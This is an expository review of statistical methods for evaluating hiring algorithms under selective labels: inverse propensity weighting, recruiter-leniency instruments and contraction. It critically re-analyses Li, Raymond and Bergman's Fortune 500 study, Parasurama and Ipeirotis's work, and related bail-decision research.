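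Their alternative weights the first step, the messages, and uses a regression to predict the replies. It was more accurate than plain weighting, regression alone or the standard doubly robust estimator, both in simulated data and in records of the platform's own randomised tests. They also measured how often an estimator picked the worse of two recommendation systems, which is closer to what a firm choosing between recruiters and an algorithm needs to know.

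Hiring similarly has two steps, the offer and the acceptance. Only about half of the Fortune 500 company's offers led to a hire, so weighting offers and predicting acceptances would give the analyst nearly twice as many successes, but the estimate would then depend on a model of who accepts.

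## Observational studies of real applicant records

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman asked whether an algorithm would have chosen better interviewees than the recruiters at a Fortune 500 company. They write that the ideal test would be an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to human or software screening. Because they had only past records, they compared the two by looking at interviewed applicants alone, by using IPW to estimate a yield for everyone the algorithms picked, and by using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters.

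### The applications and the two algorithms

The company received 258,527 applications between 2016 and 2019. *Hiring as Exploration* excludes applications from campus recruiting, applications for temporary jobs, duplicates and applications for cancelled postings, which leaves 88,666, according to the appendix of the 2024 version. Dropping the campus applicants makes selection on observables more believable, because campus recruiters meet students at visits and information sessions, and the database would not contain what they learned there.

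The remaining jobs are in financial analysis, data science, data analysis and business analysis, and all require a bachelor's degree. The 106 variables in the appendix cover the applicant's degrees, majors, university rank and region, types of past employer, race, gender and any referral by an employee, as well as the type and seniority of the job.

Li and colleagues trained the algorithms on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among the 39,947 later ones to imitate how a firm would use such algorithms. Recruiters interviewed 2,275 of these later applicants, and the firm hired about 232 (10.2%) of those interviewed.

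The supervised model is a logistic lasso that predicts whether the firm would hire an applicant after an interview. It can learn only from applicants with known outcomes, so its training data come from the 2,617 applicants whom recruiters interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Because the firm hired only about a tenth of them, Li and colleagues trained the model on samples that were half hires and half non-hires. This left roughly 500 people from whom to learn the effects of 106 variables. The trained model is a modest predictor that ranks a randomly chosen hire above a randomly chosen non-hire 64% of the time.

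The exploration model starts from the same predictions and adds a bonus for applicants whose covariates are rare in the training data. The bonus is sized so that the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's prospects. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and a bonus of two percentage points, and another has a predicted chance of 15% and a bonus of ten. The supervised model would pick the first, while the exploration model would pick the second. The firm learns more from interviewing the second applicant because it has seen few similar people, and this may improve its later choices.

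Both algorithms retrain after every 100 applicants, using only the results of picks whom the recruiters had interviewed.

### Results among interviewed applicants

The simplest comparison needs no weights because it covers only the 2,275 people whose outcomes are on file. Li and colleagues used the estimated human propensity to rank these people as the recruiters would, then took the top quarter under each ranking.

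By calculation from the published figures, the firm hired about 18% of the interviewees in the supervised model's top quarter and 20% of those in the exploration model's. It hired 9.6% of those in the recruiters' top quarter, compared with 10.2% of all interviewees. The gap between the supervised model and the recruiters is wider where their rankings disagree. The firm hired 17.8% of the interviewees whom only the supervised model placed in the top quarter, and 6.8% of those whom only the recruiters did.

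The recruiters' ranking also had almost nothing in common with the supervised model's. Of the people in the top quarter of at least one ranking, 13% were in the top quarter of both, compared with about 14% expected for two unrelated rankings.

Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the recruiters were poor judges of who would get hired. Another possible explanation is that the recruiters were good at screening out the weakest applicants, but a third matters more for the weighted estimates. An interviewee with a propensity of 30% looked good on paper. A recruiter who interviewed someone with a propensity of 2% may have acted on a whim, or may have seen something impressive that the database lacks. If recruiters often saw such things, interviewees with low propensities would be better than their records suggest, and the link between propensity and hiring would look flat or even negative.

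In a regression, interviewees with higher propensities to be interviewed were slightly less likely to be hired, and the difference was statistically significant. Either bad judgement by the recruiters or good judgement based on hidden information could explain this pattern. In the second case, weighting would produce wrong estimates, because it gives the most weight to the interviewees whom the recruiters had special reasons to see.

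### The weighted yields

The weighted estimates cover everyone the algorithms would have picked from the 39,947 later applicants. Li and colleagues estimate a hiring yield of 32% for the supervised model and 27% for the exploration model, against 10% for the recruiters. At these rates, the firm would need three or four interviews per hire instead of ten.

The estimates over time were somewhat noisy, and the difference between the two algorithms was not statistically significant. The supervised model's yield seemed to fall over the 16 months while the exploration model's stayed steadier, and by the end the two yields were almost identical. Among interviewees, the exploration model did slightly better, reversing the order found in the other comparison.

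The yields are much higher than the 18% and 20% for the interviewees the algorithms ranked highest, partly because the algorithms selected a smaller share of a larger pool. They picked 2,275 of 39,947 people, the top 6%, rather than the top quarter of a small group. Weighting may also have raised the estimates, because it gives more weight to interviewees with low propensities, who did slightly better.

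Most of the algorithms' advantage comes from people whom nobody interviewed. The supervised model's yield of 32% on 2,275 picks means about 728 hires, but the firm made only 232 hires from all its interviews in this period. Even if the model had picked all 232, at least 496 of its hires would have to come from applicants the recruiters did not interview. For the exploration model, the figure is at least 382 out of 614. Without selection on observables, the records could not show that either algorithm outperformed the recruiters.

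The 728 is too high to be a forecast of actual hires, because at about 200 applications per opening, the later applicants were competing for only about 200 openings. A more realistic interpretation is that the firm could have filled the same jobs with far fewer interviews. The old records cannot show how the hiring teams would have graded candidates if most of them had been strong.

The precision of the estimates depends on how many of the algorithms' picks the recruiters interviewed. If the recruiters were no more likely to interview those picks than other applicants, they would have interviewed about 130 of each algorithm's 2,275 picks. With 130 equally weighted interviews, the standard error of a yield near 30% would be about four points, and unequal weights would make it larger. Four points is small compared with a lead of 17 or 22 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain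 the whole lead.

### What the recruiters could see

Selection on observables is more plausible at this company than at most, since recruiters worked from a fixed set of fields in the hiring software. They probably also had little time to notice subtle signs of quality. Li and colleagues cite a study of software-engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

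Recruiters did see the exact university, but Li and colleagues report that adding finer detail to their existing variables did not improve how well their model ranked applicants. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lasso trained on a small sample may fail to use a detail that an experienced recruiter would understand at once.

The data could also be missing entire variables, not just finer versions of existing ones. The company often wanted experience with Python, R or SQL, but the variables listed in the appendix do not include programming skills. They include the number of past jobs but not years of experience. If recruiters checked résumés for Python and hiring teams valued it too, the interviewed applicants would be better than rejected ones with the same recorded covariates.

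The propensity model's ranking score of 77% means that the 106 variables leave much of the recruiters' behaviour unexplained. Some of the rest must be chance, such as which recruiter opened the file, and some could be information that the recruiters had but the variables don't record. The score does not show how much is due to each.

The lead is large enough to withstand some hidden selection by recruiters. If the rejected picks would have had half the yield of interviewed picks with the same covariates, the supervised model's yield would still be at least 16%, and the exploration model's at least 13.5%. To erase the lead, the rejected picks' yield would have to be less than about a third of their interviewed counterparts' for the supervised model, or less than about 38% for the exploration model. Recruiters who spend half a minute on a standardised form would find it hard to separate applicants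 with the same covariates that well. However, this calculation starts from the weighted estimates, so it offers no protection if the weights themselves are wrong. Li and colleagues also looked for hidden selection by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, and did not find it.

### The support check

As evidence of common support, Li and colleagues plot each pick's estimated human propensity and find "no mass at or near zero", meaning no cluster of picks whom recruiters would almost never have interviewed. How reassuring this is depends on the scale of the propensities.

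The propensity model's scores were probably too high, because Li and colleagues seem to have balanced its training data. The appendix is ambiguous about this, but their description of balancing mentions samples in which half the applicants got interviews. The model's accuracy also suggests balancing. It correctly labels 68% of interviewed applicants and 73% of rejected ones, whereas a model trained on the unbalanced pool would label almost nobody as interviewed at the usual cut-off of 50%, since few applicants had that high a chance of an interview.

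Neither the article nor the appendix mentions the undersampling correction, so the plot may show corrected or uncorrected scores, and the meaning of the finding depends on which.

If the plot shows uncorrected scores, an applicant plotted at 10% had a true chance of being interviewed of about 0.6%, or one in 160. The plot could then show no scores near zero even if the recruiters would have interviewed almost none of the picks.

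If the plot shows true probabilities, the finding is much stronger. Recruiters interviewed about 5.7% of the later applicants, so the true propensities must average about 5.7%, and most would be close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithms could avoid applicants with propensities near zero only by choosing mainly people with a far higher than average chance of an interview. This is hard to believe of the exploration model, which favors unusual applicants. The description therefore fits uncorrected scores better, although it does not prove that the plot used them.

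The weights may have used corrected scores even if the plot did not. Uncorrected scores could hardly produce the published yield of 32% in the plain weighting formula that Li and colleagues print. In that formula, the weights of the hired picks must add up to 728 to give 32%. There were only 232 hires in the period, so the average weight would have to be at least 3.1 even if the algorithm had picked all of them. But if the cut-off was 50%, then 68% of interviewees had uncorrected scores above one half, which means weights below 2.

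The researchers either corrected the scores or divided by the sum of the weights. Dividing by the sum of uncorrected weights would also give a believable number, but most of those weights would lie between 1 and 2, so the estimate would be close to a simple hire rate among people whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. The rejected applicants would hardly influence it. Li and colleagues have deposited their code and data on Zenodo, a public archive, so another analyst could check which calculation they used.

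The evidence on common support is thin. The appendix's section on it contains the same plots for the main models and for the models that predict offers. It does not report the effective sample size, the largest weight, a calibration check or a comparison between the weighted interviewees and the picks. The lasso penalty was also tuned to maximise classification accuracy, which does not reward accurate probabilities.

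### Who would get the interviews

It is easier to determine who a screening rule selects than how those applicants would have performed. The table gives the published shares for each rule and some figures calculated from them. The relative rate is the selection rate of Black and Hispanic applicants divided by everyone else's. For the recruiters, that is (9.4/13.3) / (90.6/86.7), or 0.68.

| Screening rule | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Black or Hispanic picks | Relative rate | Yield |
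|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 58.2% | 28.5% | 13.3% | – | – | – |
| Recruiters | 56.8% | 33.8% | 9.4% | 214 | 0.68 | 10% |
| Supervised model | 55.5% | 40.2% | 4.2% | 96 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Exploration model | 42.6% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 553 | 2.1 | 27% |
| Exploration model without race or gender | 63.3% | 22.6% | 14.1% | 321 | 1.1 | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised model with a quota | 57.7% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 423 | 1.5 | About 10% |

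The counts are correct only if the shares apply to all 2,275 picks. The four racial shares add up to 100% even though some applicants did not report a race, so the true counts may be slightly lower.

As a rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies treat a group's selection rate as suspect when it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The recruiters' ratio of 0.68 is below that threshold, and the supervised model's is far below it. The supervised model would interview 96 Black and Hispanic applicants, compared with the recruiters' 214. The exploration model reverses the gap, but it would select Asian applicants at only about 40% of the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. Women made up 34% of the applicants the recruiters interviewed, and they would make up 41% of the supervised model's selections and 38% of the exploration model's.

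Disparities of this kind are common in deployed systems. Bommasani and colleagues found that, in the records of the vendor they studied, about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm's recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US standards.

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm can increase diversity without lowering yield, because the exploration model's yield and its share of Black and Hispanic interviewees are both more than double the recruiters'. The evidence on whom the model selects is direct, but the evidence on yield is weakest for the applicants who account for the difference between the model's choices and the recruiters'.

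The exploration model would pick 553 Black and Hispanic applicants, but the recruiters interviewed only 214 in the whole period, so at least 339 of the model's picks had no interview. The overlap was probably far smaller than 214, because recruiters interviewed about 4% of Black and Hispanic applicants. If they interviewed the model's picks at that rate, about 22 people would represent all 553.

There are even fewer successes. Black and Hispanic candidates made up under 5% of hires in the full records. If that share held in the later period, there were fewer than 12 such hires, and only those whom the model would also have picked count towards its yield. The firm would then have hired at most about 5.5% of its Black and Hispanic interviewees and at least 10.7% of the others. If the model's 553 Black and Hispanic picks had yielded no more than 5.5%, its other 1,722 picks would need a yield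 of about 34% to bring the total to 27%.

The model may well have found stronger Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, as it is meant to do. But the published yield covers all its picks together, so it does not show how the Black and Hispanic applicants it picked would have fared, and a separate estimate for them would depend on a handful of people.

Li and colleagues also cite as evidence that the model did not reduce its share of Black and Hispanic picks over the 16 months. They suggest that these applicants' outcomes were good enough that the model did not lower its predictions. The model may also have had too few results, about 22, to revise them. The bonus for uncertainty shrinks only as results come in, so a model that gets few results keeps exploring. They acknowledge that neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning during the study, and they think the short period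 and small sample may be why.

To see how the models would learn if every applicant's outcome were known, they ran simulations with invented outcomes for all applicants. In one, the hiring prospects of Black applicants rose steadily during 2018 until the firm would have hired all of them. The exploration model quickly shifted towards Black applicants, while the supervised model took much longer because it had been selecting so few of them for interviews. These simulations support the argument for exploring when applicants change, but they are not evidence about the real applicants' yield.

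The quota result shows how unstable the weighted yields may be. When Li and colleagues made the supervised model select Black and Hispanic applicants roughly in proportion to the pool, its estimated yield fell from 32% to about 10%. They explain that because applications arrive continuously, the model must choose about one such applicant from every batch of 100, whether the batch contains many strong ones or none.

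That can't account for the whole fall. Without the quota, about 96% of the picks were White or Asian, and their yield must have been at least 29% for the total to reach 32%. With the quota, White and Asian applicants were still 81% of the picks. At a yield of 29%, they would have brought the total to about 24% even if the firm had hired none of the others. The quota version may have picked different White and Asian applicants, since it retrains on its own results and its White share dropped from 40% to 24%. Noise in the weights could also explain some of the fall. A firm that used this comparison to choose between a quota and an exploration bonus would be relying on estimates that moved 22 points when less than a fifth of the picks had to change.

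Removing race and gender from the exploration model lowered the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and reduced the yield only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants are common in this pool, so being Asian lowered an applicant's bonus when the model could use race. Without race, applicants with unusual education or work histories appeared more distinctive, and many of them were Asian.

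### Weights in the training data: eight technology firms

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025), the other large use of these weights in hiring, examines whether a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women leads to equal numbers among the people hired. A vendor of human-resources software provided records of 799,108 applicants to 3,608 job postings at eight US technology companies. On average, a posting attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screening, seven got past the first interview and two received offers.

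They argue that the effect of an equal shortlist depends on how closely the screening algorithm agrees with the hiring manager. Suppose a job attracts far more men than women. The firm then has to lower the screening threshold for women to shortlist equal numbers, so the shortlisted women have lower screening scores on average. If the manager judges by the same criteria as the algorithm, those women will also look weaker in the manager's judgment, and the firm will hire fewer of them. If the manager's criteria are unrelated to the algorithm's, the lower scores do not matter and the hires are balanced.

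To measure this agreement, they needed both scores for every applicant. They had recruiters' screening decisions for everyone, but managers' decisions only for the 117,776 people who passed the screening, about 15% of the total. So they trained two models on the text of résumés and job descriptions, one to predict the screening decision and one to predict the manager's. When training the second, they gave more weight to shortlisted applicants who had been less likely to pass the screening.

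Li and colleagues use the weights to average the outcomes of an algorithm's picks, whereas Parasurama and Ipeirotis use them earlier, when training a prediction model, so that shortlisted applicants who resemble rejected ones count for more. The model then predicts the score a manager would give each of the 799,108 applicants, including the 85% whom no manager assessed. This is a form of outcome regression with a weighted training sample, so any error in the model carries directly into the results.

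The average correlation between the two scores was 0.43. It was highest in finance and accounting (0.49) and lower in legal and public-relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because résumés reveal technical skills more clearly than social ones. For jobs where women were the minority, an equal shortlist raised their share from 31% of applicants to 50% of the shortlist, but only to 41% of the finalists the manager chose. In engineering, the corresponding figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. The 41% and 36% are outputs of the paper's theoretical model, calculated using the estimated correlations, not counts of actual finalists.

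Parasurama and Ipeirotis address the assumptions behind the weights in one sentence, which says that the weighting is unbiased "as long as there is noise in the selection process" and refers to work by the economist Bo Cowgill. Noise helps to provide common support, because inconsistent recruiters will sometimes let through people of every kind. It does not provide selection on observables, because an inconsistent recruiter can still act on information missing from the data.

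The paper reports no distribution of propensities, no effective sample size and no test for hidden selection. Its screening model ranks a shortlisted applicant above a rejected one 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the model in *Hiring as Exploration*. The firms differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the full text of a résumé plausibly contains much that the 106 variables in the other model omit. This reduces the concern about hidden selection but increases the concern about thin support.

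The manager model ranks applicants correctly 68% of the time, but Parasurama and Ipeirotis measured this only on the 11,357 shortlisted people in their test data. The other 62,400 had no manager's decision to compare with a prediction, so the test does not show whether the weights made the model accurate for them. If the model's scores for those people are mostly noise, the two scores would look less related than they are, and the theory would overestimate how well equal shortlists work. In the simulated loan decisions described earlier, training with such weights did little to correct for hidden selection.

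### What a hire measures

Even a perfect estimate of the hiring yield would show only how often the firm would hire the algorithm's picks. Li and colleagues define quality by whether the firm would hire the applicant because firms buy these tools mainly to fill jobs with acceptable people.

A hire also requires the candidate to accept. Zhao and Wei warn that interviews, offers and accepted jobs measure different things, and that each is affected by factors such as the employer's brand and the labour market. An algorithm trained on hires may learn to avoid excellent candidates who usually have better offers elsewhere.

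Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with models trained to predict offers. Both algorithms still had a higher estimated offer rate than the recruiters, whose rate was 18.9%, so the advantage does not come only from finding people who will accept an offer. But the Black and Hispanic share of those selected fell from 4.2% to 1.2% (about 27 of 2,275 people) for the supervised model, and from 24% to 15% for the exploration model. A firm's choice between two reasonable definitions of success could therefore matter a great deal to these applicants.

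Job performance would be a better measure of quality, but only 296 people in the training period had performance ratings, too few to train a model to predict them. Li and colleagues instead checked whether the scores from their existing models were related to how people did after being hired, using mid-year ratings for 180 workers and promotion records for 233.

Workers the recruiters had been more likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating, and this relationship was statistically significant. The algorithms' scores were mostly positively related to ratings and promotions, but usually not to a statistically significant degree. The supervised model trained on offers predicted top ratings but not promotions, while the exploration model trained on hires predicted promotions but not top ratings.

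These results depend on very few people. About 13% of workers got the top rating and 8% won a promotion, or about 23 and 19 people. All of them had also passed the résumé screen, the interviews and the offer stage. Someone who looked weak on paper and was still hired probably had other strengths, so a negative link between the recruiters' preferences and later ratings could appear even if the recruiters were good judges. Li and colleagues warn that this selection may be strong, and claim only that they found no evidence that recruiters were giving up likely hires to get better workers.

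Parasurama and Ipeirotis give a theoretical reason why a high yield could be a poor guide to the quality of the people hired. They treat the screening score and the manager's score as two noisy signals of how good a worker an applicant would be. If the accuracy of each signal is fixed, the firm learns more when the signals are less alike, because a second signal that repeats the first adds no information. In their model, the average quality of hires is highest when the two scores are unrelated.

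An algorithm trained on past hires learns to predict what the managers will approve, which brings its scores closer to theirs. Its yield would be high almost by design, because the managers would approve most of the people it sent them. Another algorithm might predict future performance equally well using different criteria. Its yield would be lower, because the managers would reject more of its picks, but the people who passed both tests would be better workers. Parasurama and Ipeirotis could not test this on real outcomes because their records contain no job performance data, so they used a simulation.

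## Tests that use random assignment of applicants to recruiters

The yields of 32% and 27% that *Hiring as Exploration* reports for its two algorithms hold only if recruiters did not act on information missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters passed far more applicants to interview than others. Li and colleagues used both facts to look for signs that recruiters had acted on such information, and to check whether the algorithms' scores predict hiring among applicants whose chance of an interview depended on their recruiter.

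### Comparing strict and lenient recruiters

Suppose two recruiters each review 1,000 applications drawn at random from the same pool. The two sets of applicants should be alike on average, even in traits nobody recorded. The stricter recruiter passes 40 applicants and the firm hires six of them, a yield of 15%. The more lenient one passes 80 and the firm hires eight, a yield of 10%.

If the lenient recruiter passed the same kinds of people as the strict one plus 40 more, the firm hired only two of the extra 40, a yield of 5%. These 40 are marginal applicants, who get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. Their low yield means that recruiters choose better applicants first. If the firm had hired 12 of the lenient recruiter's 80, both recruiters' yields would be 15%, and there would be no evidence that recruiters can tell good applicants from slightly worse ones.

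An analyst looks for hidden information by making the same comparison among applicants with the same covariates. If the yield still falls as recruiters become more lenient, the recruiters must be ranking applicants by information that isn't in the data.

### Measuring leniency

Li and colleagues follow a method from Jeffrey Kling's 2006 study of prison sentences and later earnings. They give each applicant a number that describes the assigned recruiter:

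leniency = interviews the recruiter gave to other applicants / number of the recruiter's other applicants

A recruiter's leniency is calculated without the applicant's own case, because an outstanding applicant would otherwise make the recruiter look more lenient. If a recruiter reviews 51 people and interviews three, the leniency is 2/50 for each of those three and 3/50 for the other 48.

This number is a noisy measure of the recruiter's true tendency. If a recruiter passes 5% of applicants in the long run, the rate measured from 50 applicants has a standard error of about three percentage points. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to this kind of study, explains how such noise can bias estimates when there are many decision-makers. It recommends Kolesár's (2013) unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, which avoids this bias even with many decision-makers or control variables.

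The method also needs four conditions:

- Recruiters must differ in leniency.
- Chance must decide who gets which recruiter, at least among people applying for similar jobs.
- The recruiter must affect the outcome only through the interview decision. This fails if lenient recruiters also coach their candidates or write them warmer introductions.
- More lenient recruiters must pass everyone whom stricter ones would pass. Economists call this monotonicity.

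*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) states monotonicity for bail decisions: if one judge would release a defendant, every judge who is more lenient on average would too. Real decision-makers may violate this assumption. Suppose the strict recruiter's 40 picks are all physicists and the lenient one's 80 are all business graduates. Subtracting the strict recruiter's totals from the lenient one's still gives two hires among 40 people, but the result doesn't describe any actual group of 40 applicants.

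### The tests at the Fortune 500 company

The leniency analysis covers 54 recruiters who each reviewed more than 50 applications. After adjusting for job type, seniority and location, the recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passes 50% more applicants than the one at the 25th. In a sample of 37,662 applicants, being assigned a recruiter one standard deviation more lenient raised the chance of an interview by 9.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. The company interviews about 5% of applicants, so a few very lenient recruiters probably account for much of this variation.

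If applicants are randomly assigned, they should be similar on average whether their recruiter is lenient or strict. Li and colleagues checked seven characteristics and found no statistically significant differences: four categories of race or ethnicity, gender, having a master's degree, and having a referral. The largest difference was in the share of applicants with a referral, which was 1.1 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in recruiter leniency.

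The evidence on monotonicity is more mixed. According to the appendix of the 2024 version of *Hiring as Exploration*, a more lenient recruiter raised the chance of an interview in every group examined, but the effect for Hispanic applicants was half the overall size and not statistically significant. Li and colleagues also trained one model to imitate strict recruiters and another to imitate lenient ones, and the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 across all applicants.

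They read this as a sign that the two kinds of recruiter have similar preferences. But the correlation was higher within each racial group, ranging from 0.70 for Asian applicants to 0.86 for Black applicants. The pooled correlation can be lower than the correlation in every group when strict and lenient recruiters favour different groups, which would violate monotonicity. Both models also contain estimation error, which lowers the correlation even if the recruiters agree.

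The main test plots the yield among interviewed applicants against their recruiters' leniency. Li and colleagues found that yield changed little or rose slightly with leniency, whether or not they controlled for applicants' education, work history and demographics. They conclude that strict recruiters were no better at picking people, on either recorded or unrecorded traits.

Another check borrows a technique from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail judges. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict hiring using only applicants interviewed by lenient recruiters, then applied it to other applicants interviewed by strict or lenient recruiters. If strict recruiters had been better at using hidden information, their interviewees would have been hired more often than the model predicted. The predictions matched the actual hiring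 rates for both groups.

### What a flat relation can hide

The calibration test compares strict recruiters with lenient ones, so it cannot detect hidden information that both groups use to the same degree.

A flat relation between recruiters' pass rates and their yields can also miss selection on traits that the covariates omit. The covariates seem to omit programming skills, for example. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records, and 400 of them know Python. The firm would hire 40 of the 400 (10%) and 12 of the other 600 (2%). Recruiters can see who knows Python and pass only applicants who do. A strict recruiter passes 40 people, of whom the firm hires four. A lenient one passes 300, of whom the firm hires 30. Both yields are 10%, so the relation is flat. IPW would assume a yield of 10% for all 1,000 applicants, but the true figure is 5.2%.

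The drop would show up only if some recruiter passed more than 400 people and had to start taking applicants without Python. In the company's data, the plotted pass rates run from 0 to about 30%. The flat relation is therefore evidence against rare hidden traits, because lenient recruiters would have run out of people who had them. It is much weaker evidence against traits that a third or more of similar applicants share.

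### Marginal applicants

Random assignment also allows a comparison of the algorithms' scores that does not assume selection on observables. The yield of marginal applicants is the extra hires per applicant divided by the extra interviews per applicant. For the two recruiters from the start of this section, the yield is (0.8% − 0.6%) / (8% − 4%), or 5%. With 54 recruiters, an instrumental-variables regression can estimate this yield. The instrument is recruiter leniency, which changes who gets an interview but has no other link to the outcome.

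Li and colleagues split applicants at the median of each algorithm's score and estimated the marginal yield in each half. They did the same for offers, using the models trained to predict offers. Standard errors are in brackets in the table. Those for the gaps are calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that the two halves are independent.

| Outcome and model | Low scores | High scores | Gap in points |
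|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, supervised model | 5.6% (1.3) | 8.5% (2.3) | 2.9 (2.6) |
| Hired, exploration model | 6.3% (1.2) | 8.5% (2.6) | 2.2 (2.9) |
| Offered, supervised model | 11.1% (2.5) | 18.3% (3.3) | 7.2 (4.1) |
| Offered, exploration model | 10.8% (2.2) | 16.8% (3.4) | 6.0 (4.1) |

Li and colleagues describe a policy that would use these gaps by treating every high-scoring applicant as if a lenient recruiter had reviewed them, and every low-scoring applicant as if a strict one had. Replacing 100 low-scoring marginal applicants with 100 high-scoring ones would lead to about three more hires under the supervised model and two more under the exploration model.

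All four gaps favour the algorithms, which gives some support for the direction of the gain. But each is less than two standard errors from zero, and the four are not independent because they come from the same recruiters and overlapping sets of applicants.

The true gain from the algorithms' own picks could be much larger than three points. A "high score" here means the top half of applicants, while the algorithms would interview only about the top 6%, who should do better than people just above the median. The marginal estimates do not show whether the gain is close to the lead of 17 to 22 points in the weighted yields.

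The estimates cover only marginal applicants, whom at least a lenient recruiter would interview, so they leave out anyone whom every recruiter would reject. Marginal applicants can differ demographically from the applicants a model would pick from the whole pool. Under the exploration model, 9.8% of high-scoring marginal applicants were Black or Hispanic, compared with 24.3% of the model's picks from the whole pool.

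Li and colleagues conclude that following the exploration model for marginal applicants would raise both yield and diversity. Among these applicants, 9.8% of those the model scored high were Black or Hispanic, against 6.9% of those it scored low, a gap of about one standard error. The corresponding result for the supervised model is much firmer. Only 4.5% of its high-scoring marginal applicants were Black or Hispanic, against 13.9% of its low-scoring ones.

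### Why the marginal rates look too low

All four marginal hiring rates are below the recruiters' overall yield of 10.2%, which seems inconsistent with a flat relation between leniency and yield. If lenient and strict recruiters have the same yield, the extra applicants that lenient recruiters select must be hired at the same rate as the others.

The overall marginal rate is probably about 7%. Li and colleagues found that a lenient recruiter raised the chance of an interview by about the same amount at every score, so the high-scoring and low-scoring halves should contribute equally. The midpoint of their rates is 7.1% for the supervised model and 7.4% for the exploration model. The shortfall from 10.2% is about two standard errors, so chance could only just explain it.

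Differences in samples and controls offer another explanation. The 10.2% is a simple average over all interviews, while the marginal rate gives more weight to jobs in which recruiters disagree most about how many people to pass. Here is an invented case with 1,000 applicants per recruiter for each job:

| Job | Strict recruiter | Lenient recruiter | Extra interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 6 hires from 40 | 9 hires from 60 | 3 hires from 20 |
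| Financial analysis | 2 hires from 40 | 5 hires from 100 | 3 hires from 60 |

The yield is 15% in data science and 5% in financial analysis, whichever recruiter does the screening, so within each job it does not vary with leniency. The average over all 240 interviews is 9.2%. But most of the extra interviews are in financial analysis, so the marginal yield is 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. Noise in measured leniency could make the results more puzzling, because it flattens the plotted relation between leniency and yield. It does not have this effect on the marginal rates, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same proportion.

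The worrying explanation for users of IPW is that recruiters really did put better applicants first. They would probably have needed unrecorded information to do so, because interviewees who looked more attractive to recruiters on paper were slightly less likely to be hired. In that case, the weighted yields would be too high. The published results do not settle which explanation is right. A firm with the data could make progress by calculating the average and marginal yields on the same sample, with the same controls.

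### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a way to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers using only recorded outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues call it contraction, because it starts from the decisions of the most lenient person and shrinks them. In hiring, it would work like this:

1. Find the most lenient recruiter. Suppose this person reviewed 1,000 applicants and passed 200, of whom the firm hired 20.
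2. Choose a stricter recruiter to compare with. Suppose this one passed 50 of 1,000 similar applicants and the firm hired six, a yield of 12%.
3. Have the algorithm rank the lenient recruiter's 200 interviewees.
4. Remove the 150 with the lowest scores, which leaves 50, the same number as the stricter recruiter passed.
5. Count the hires among the remaining 50. If the firm hired nine, the yield is 18%.

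The analyst knows the outcomes of all 50 people and needs no weights or propensities. Random assignment makes the two pools comparable, so the algorithm's advantage over the stricter recruiter cannot come from having better applicants. The method's main attraction is that this remains true even if recruiters act on hidden information.

The 18% is the yield of a lenient recruiter followed by an algorithm, not of the algorithm working alone. Working alone, the algorithm would choose the 50 applicants it ranked highest out of all 1,000. If the lenient recruiter had passed only 15 of those, contraction fills the other 35 places with people the algorithm ranked lower. If the recruiter turned away 800 people for good reasons that are not in the data, the algorithm also gets credit for avoiding them.

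Contraction works best when the most lenient decision-maker selects nearly everyone, because that person's judgement then has little effect on who is selected. It uses only that person's cases, so the sample can be small, and it cannot evaluate an algorithm that selects a larger share of people than that person did. At the Fortune 500 company, the most lenient recruiters passed about 30% of applicants, which is enough to evaluate algorithms that select 6%, but they still rejected at least two-thirds of the people they saw.

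### Lenient judges in bail decisions

Contraction is better suited to bail decisions because judges release most defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used the method to test whether an algorithm that predicts defendants' behaviour could improve on judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, until the overall jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the results with those of the stricter judges on similar defendants.

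In one policy simulation in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce the share in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These simulations cover the whole caseload, while contraction tests only how well the algorithm chooses additional defendants to jail from those whom lenient judges released.

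Outcomes are missing for about 95% of applicants in résumé screening, compared with a minority of defendants in bail decisions. A hiring algorithm is useful mainly if it finds good people among the applicants with missing outcomes, so the success of contraction in the courts is only weak evidence that it would work for a firm.

### Newer methods for selective labels

Random assignment can also narrow the worst-case bounds on an algorithm's yield. Suppose the algorithm would pick 50 people from each recruiter's 1,000 applicants. The strict recruiter interviewed five of the 50 and the firm hired two, so the algorithm's yield lies between 4% and 94%. The lenient recruiter interviewed 20 of the 50 and the firm hired six, so the yield lies between 12% and 72%. Because random assignment makes the pools alike, the yield must lie in both ranges, so it is at least 12%. If the recruiters' own yield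 is 10%, then, ignoring sampling error, the algorithm's yield is higher than theirs whatever hidden information they used.

Rambachan and colleagues fit bounds of this kind into their framework, which limits how much rejected and interviewed people can differ. The limit then comes from other decision-makers' results instead of the analyst's judgement. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* derives related bounds and uses them to train algorithms. With two decision-makers and a yes-or-no outcome, its bounds are the same as those Balke and Pearl published in 1994.

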